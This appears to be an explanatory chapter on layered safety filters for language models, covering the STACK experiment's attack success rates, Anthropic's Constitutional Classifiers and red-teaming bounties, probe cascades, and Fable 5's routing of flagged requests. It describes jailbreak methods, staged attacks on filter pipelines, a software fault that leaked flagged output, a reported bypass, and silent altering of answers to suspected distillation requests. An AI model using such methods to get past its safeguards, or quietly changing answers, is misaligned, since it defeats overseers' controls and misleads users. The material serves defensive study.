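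All three classifiers learned from similar data, so the probe's advantage probably came from its different input, the guarded model's own processing of the text. Using that input may also reduce the problem of requests that only the guarded model can interpret. The team chose the weights for each average on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for averaging the probe with the larger classifier.

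An operator can check two filters for shared errors by counting the harmful texts that both miss. Suppose one filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and another misses 150. If their errors were independent, about 15 prompts would get past both. If 80 get past both, the second filter stops only 20 of the 100 that the first one misses, even though it catches 85% of harmful prompts overall.

### False alarms across layers

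When any layer can block a text, false alarms add up across layers, as they do across the repeated checks in erase-and-check. Three layers that each have a 1% false positive rate would together flag 2.97% of harmless texts if their errors were independent, and only 1% if they always flagged the same ones. However, layers that wrongly flag the same harmless texts may also miss the same harmful ones.

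An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms must raise the thresholds when adding a filter. For example, suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 30% at a rate of 0.5%. Two such filters, each set to 0.5%, would have a combined false positive rate of at most 1%. If their misses were independent, only 9% of harmful texts would get past both. But if the second filter missed 80% of what the first one missed, 24% would get through. The pair would then miss more harmful texts than one filter at 1%, and cost twice as much to run.

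### An experiment on layered safeguards

In *STACK* (2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built several pipelines from publicly available models and compared them at the same refusal rate. Each pipeline guarded Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and used a single guard model as both the input filter and the output filter. This is a demanding test of layering, because the guard model's weaknesses affect both checks.

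The harmful requests came from two sets. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. ClearHarm has weapons-related requests that have no plausible harmless purpose. GPT-4o judged each answer against the original request, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest possible rating for both how specific and how convincing it was.

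McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds by scoring 4,000 harmless queries and the guarded model's answers to them. They allowed the two filters to block up to 15% of these exchanges in total and divided the refusals between the filters as evenly as possible. If the filters' errors were independent, each could have a false positive rate of about 7.8%. The team acknowledges that 15% is too high for most practical uses, so the comparison favours the defence.

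Four of the six guard models were existing ones. The team made the other two by giving general-purpose models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, a few-shot prompt (instructions followed by a few worked examples). The instructions were to ignore any stated purpose and judge only whether the information could help someone cause harm. The examples included a harmful request presented as academic work and a genuine question about laboratory safety. The filter's score was the probability that the next word would be "yes" rather than "no".

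The table gives the attack success rate for three existing black-box attacks. Each attack made many attempts per request and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Guard model | Persuasive rewording, StrongREJECT | Persuasive rewording, ClearHarm | Rewriting within a template, ClearHarm | Random alterations, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemma 2, few-shot prompt | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
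| Qwen3, few-shot prompt | 33% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 100% | 4% |

The pipeline stopped all three attacks on ClearHarm when it used the prompted Gemma 2 for its filters. ShieldGemma did less well, although Google made it by fine-tuning the same Gemma 2 model. Evidently, fine-tuning for safety doesn't guarantee a better filter than clear instructions. But the instructions suited ClearHarm well, because they focused on dangerous information and the requests were about weapons. On the broader StrongREJECT set, 12% of the persuasive rewordings still succeeded.

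WildGuard's results show that an average over many kinds of harm can be misleading. The template attack succeeded on only 4% of StrongREJECT requests but on every request in ClearHarm, where the harm would be greatest. Using WildGuard for both filters gave no protection on ClearHarm.

None of these attacks was designed for a pipeline with filters. A staged attack, which targets the components one at a time, succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the prompted Gemma 2 pipeline. It succeeded on 33% when it was developed on a substitute pipeline instead of the target.

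McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component blocked a request. A filter often returns a fixed message, while a language model's refusals vary in wording, so they suggest having the guarded model write the refusals for the filters too. Response times can also reveal the component, because a pipeline that stops at the input filter answers sooner. To prevent this, an operator can run the remaining stages even after one has flagged the request. This adds little computation if the filters block few requests.

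They also advise developers not to publish their filters, or closely related models, as downloadable weights or as a separate moderation service. A filter should differ from the models an attacker could practice on, for example by being trained on private data or built from an unpublished model. Most operators of encoder filters start from public weights, so private training data is the more realistic option. Private data may not be enough, since triggers found on one sentiment classifier also lowered the accuracy of another trained on different film reviews.

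### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak styles. They also added ordinary harmless texts to limit false alarms.

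This method lets a developer respond to a new kind of misuse by changing the rules and generating new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because the classifier learns from them to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary questions about the same dangerous subject.

The output filter has to judge an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. For an answer of T tokens with the label y, training minimises

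L = λL_LM + Σₜ BCE(y, p(harmful | first t tokens))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, summed over every position from 1 to T. L_LM, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss and helps prevent overfitting. The classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one will be harmful. If its score exceeds the threshold at any point, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively participated. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that would get the prototype to give detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected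 model would give.

One report seemed to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The prototype was also far too strict to deploy, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team built another version from a smaller Claude model, with more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests using kinds of attack held out from its training, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computation rose by 23.7%. This version was practical to deploy, but the thousands of hours of attacks had tested the stricter prototype. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports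 that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection can still be valuable because a complex scientific process has many steps. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6%. But this calculation, like multiplying the miss rates of separate filters, assumes independence. A method that works for one question is likely to work for others, and a universal jailbreak is the extreme case.

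### Reading the prompt with the answer

The first-generation output filter classified the answer without reading the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the guarded model to write answers that looked harmless on their own but made sense to someone who knew the question. They replaced the filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it.

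McKenzie and colleagues did the opposite and withheld the prompt from the output filter, so that wording that fools the input filter could not directly affect the output filter. Both arguments are about linked failures. Separate inputs make it harder for one text to fool both filters, but they leave the output filter without information it sometimes needs.

The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

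| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters, but the counts are small. At the separate filters' rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. All three newer systems read the prompt with the answer, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. This is better evidence that the change helped, although the test questions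 and rewards also changed between rounds. There are too few results to establish that the last system is more robust than the other two that read the prompt with the answer.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. They found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. When a bounty programme finds no successful attack, that is therefore limited evidence that the system would withstand more determined attackers.

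Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

### From a cheap check to a costly one

A cascade runs an inexpensive classifier on every text and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per text and the first sends on a share e, the average cost is

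c = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what the larger classifier would use on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removed nearly all of that 77%. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell to about 0.055 times that of the larger classifier alone.

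Unlike two filters that can each block a text, a cascade blocks a text only if both stages flag it. A harmful text therefore gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful texts and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. False alarms are much less of a problem because the second stage can overrule the first. In Anthropic's system, fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe sent to the second stage ended in a refusal.

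The first stage can therefore use a low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough in the two-stage cascade to send on the vast majority of known attacks. In the final system, the second stage adds the two raw scores instead of relying on the larger classifier alone:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe calculates its score from the guarded model's internal vectors much as an encoder filter's last layer does from h. Training the probe is harder because the label describes the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. If two exchanges with opposite labels begin with the same harmless question, ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared beginning.

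To avoid this, the team averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight based on this average, z̄ₜ:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The probe was trained with τ = 1, so a position with an average score of 3 counts almost 3,000 times as much in the loss as one with an average score of −5. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless beginning a low score with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm receives most of the weight and raises the loss sharply. The averaging also stops one unusual token from causing an alarm.

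### What carries over to small encoders

Anthropic's red-teaming results are weak evidence of how a small encoder would do in the same place, because the company's classifiers aren't small encoders. Anthropic fine-tuned most of them from Claude models, and the probe needs the guarded model's internal vectors, which an operator who uses the model through an online service normally can't access. In Anthropic's own tests, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that robustness increased steadily with size.

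The training method transfers more easily, because examples generated from written rules can train any classifier. The same rules could produce the difficult harmless examples that many encoder filters' training data lacks. An encoder can also classify the prompt and answer together if both fit in its input window.

Encoders suit the first stage of a cascade because they are fast and the second stage can correct their false alarms. If an encoder uses a fiftieth of the compute of a large guard and passes 10% of texts to it, the cascade uses 12% of the compute needed to run the large guard on everything. The relevant measure is then the encoder's recall at a false positive rate of 10%, which is usually much higher than at 1%. Minko and colleagues' encoder, however, also made final decisions to block, so some of its false alarms never reached the larger guard.

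Checking an answer while the model writes it is less efficient with an encoder than with a decoder. A decoder can store its earlier calculations and process only the new tokens. In an encoder, each new token can change the vectors of all the earlier ones, so the filter has to process the whole text again at every check. Checking a 2,000-token answer after every 100 tokens means processing 21,000 tokens with an encoder, compared with 2,000 with a decoder. An operator could check less often, but more of a harmful answer might then reach the user before the filter stops it.

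### Responses to a flagged request

A pipeline can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes classifiers that do this for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead of Fable 5, and the system tells the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses two key papers to explain how these filters work and how Anthropic's approach developed.

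Switching models makes false alarms less costly, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose intervening on a harmless request costs c, and intervening on a harmful one prevents harm worth m. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, intervening is worthwhile when

p > c / (c + m)

If a refusal takes away 1 unit of benefit from the user and prevents 99 units of harm, the threshold is 1%. If a weaker answer takes away only 0.2 units of benefit and prevents the same harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%. This assumes that the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't, and that the weaker model can't provide the same harmful help.

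That second assumption doesn't always hold. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore withholds little, although it would matter for tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

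Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may then reach only harmless material, but the margin does not protect against a universal jailbreak.

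Users need to know when a weaker model has answered to judge how far to trust the answer, but telling them may make the safeguard easier for attackers to probe. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem by making all refusals look alike. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable 5 initially altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. After researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, Anthropic apologised and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible.

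In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had reduced the false alarms by rewriting the biology rules with advice from experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a less capable model fell by about 85%, mainly because the classifier let Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, now Opus 5.
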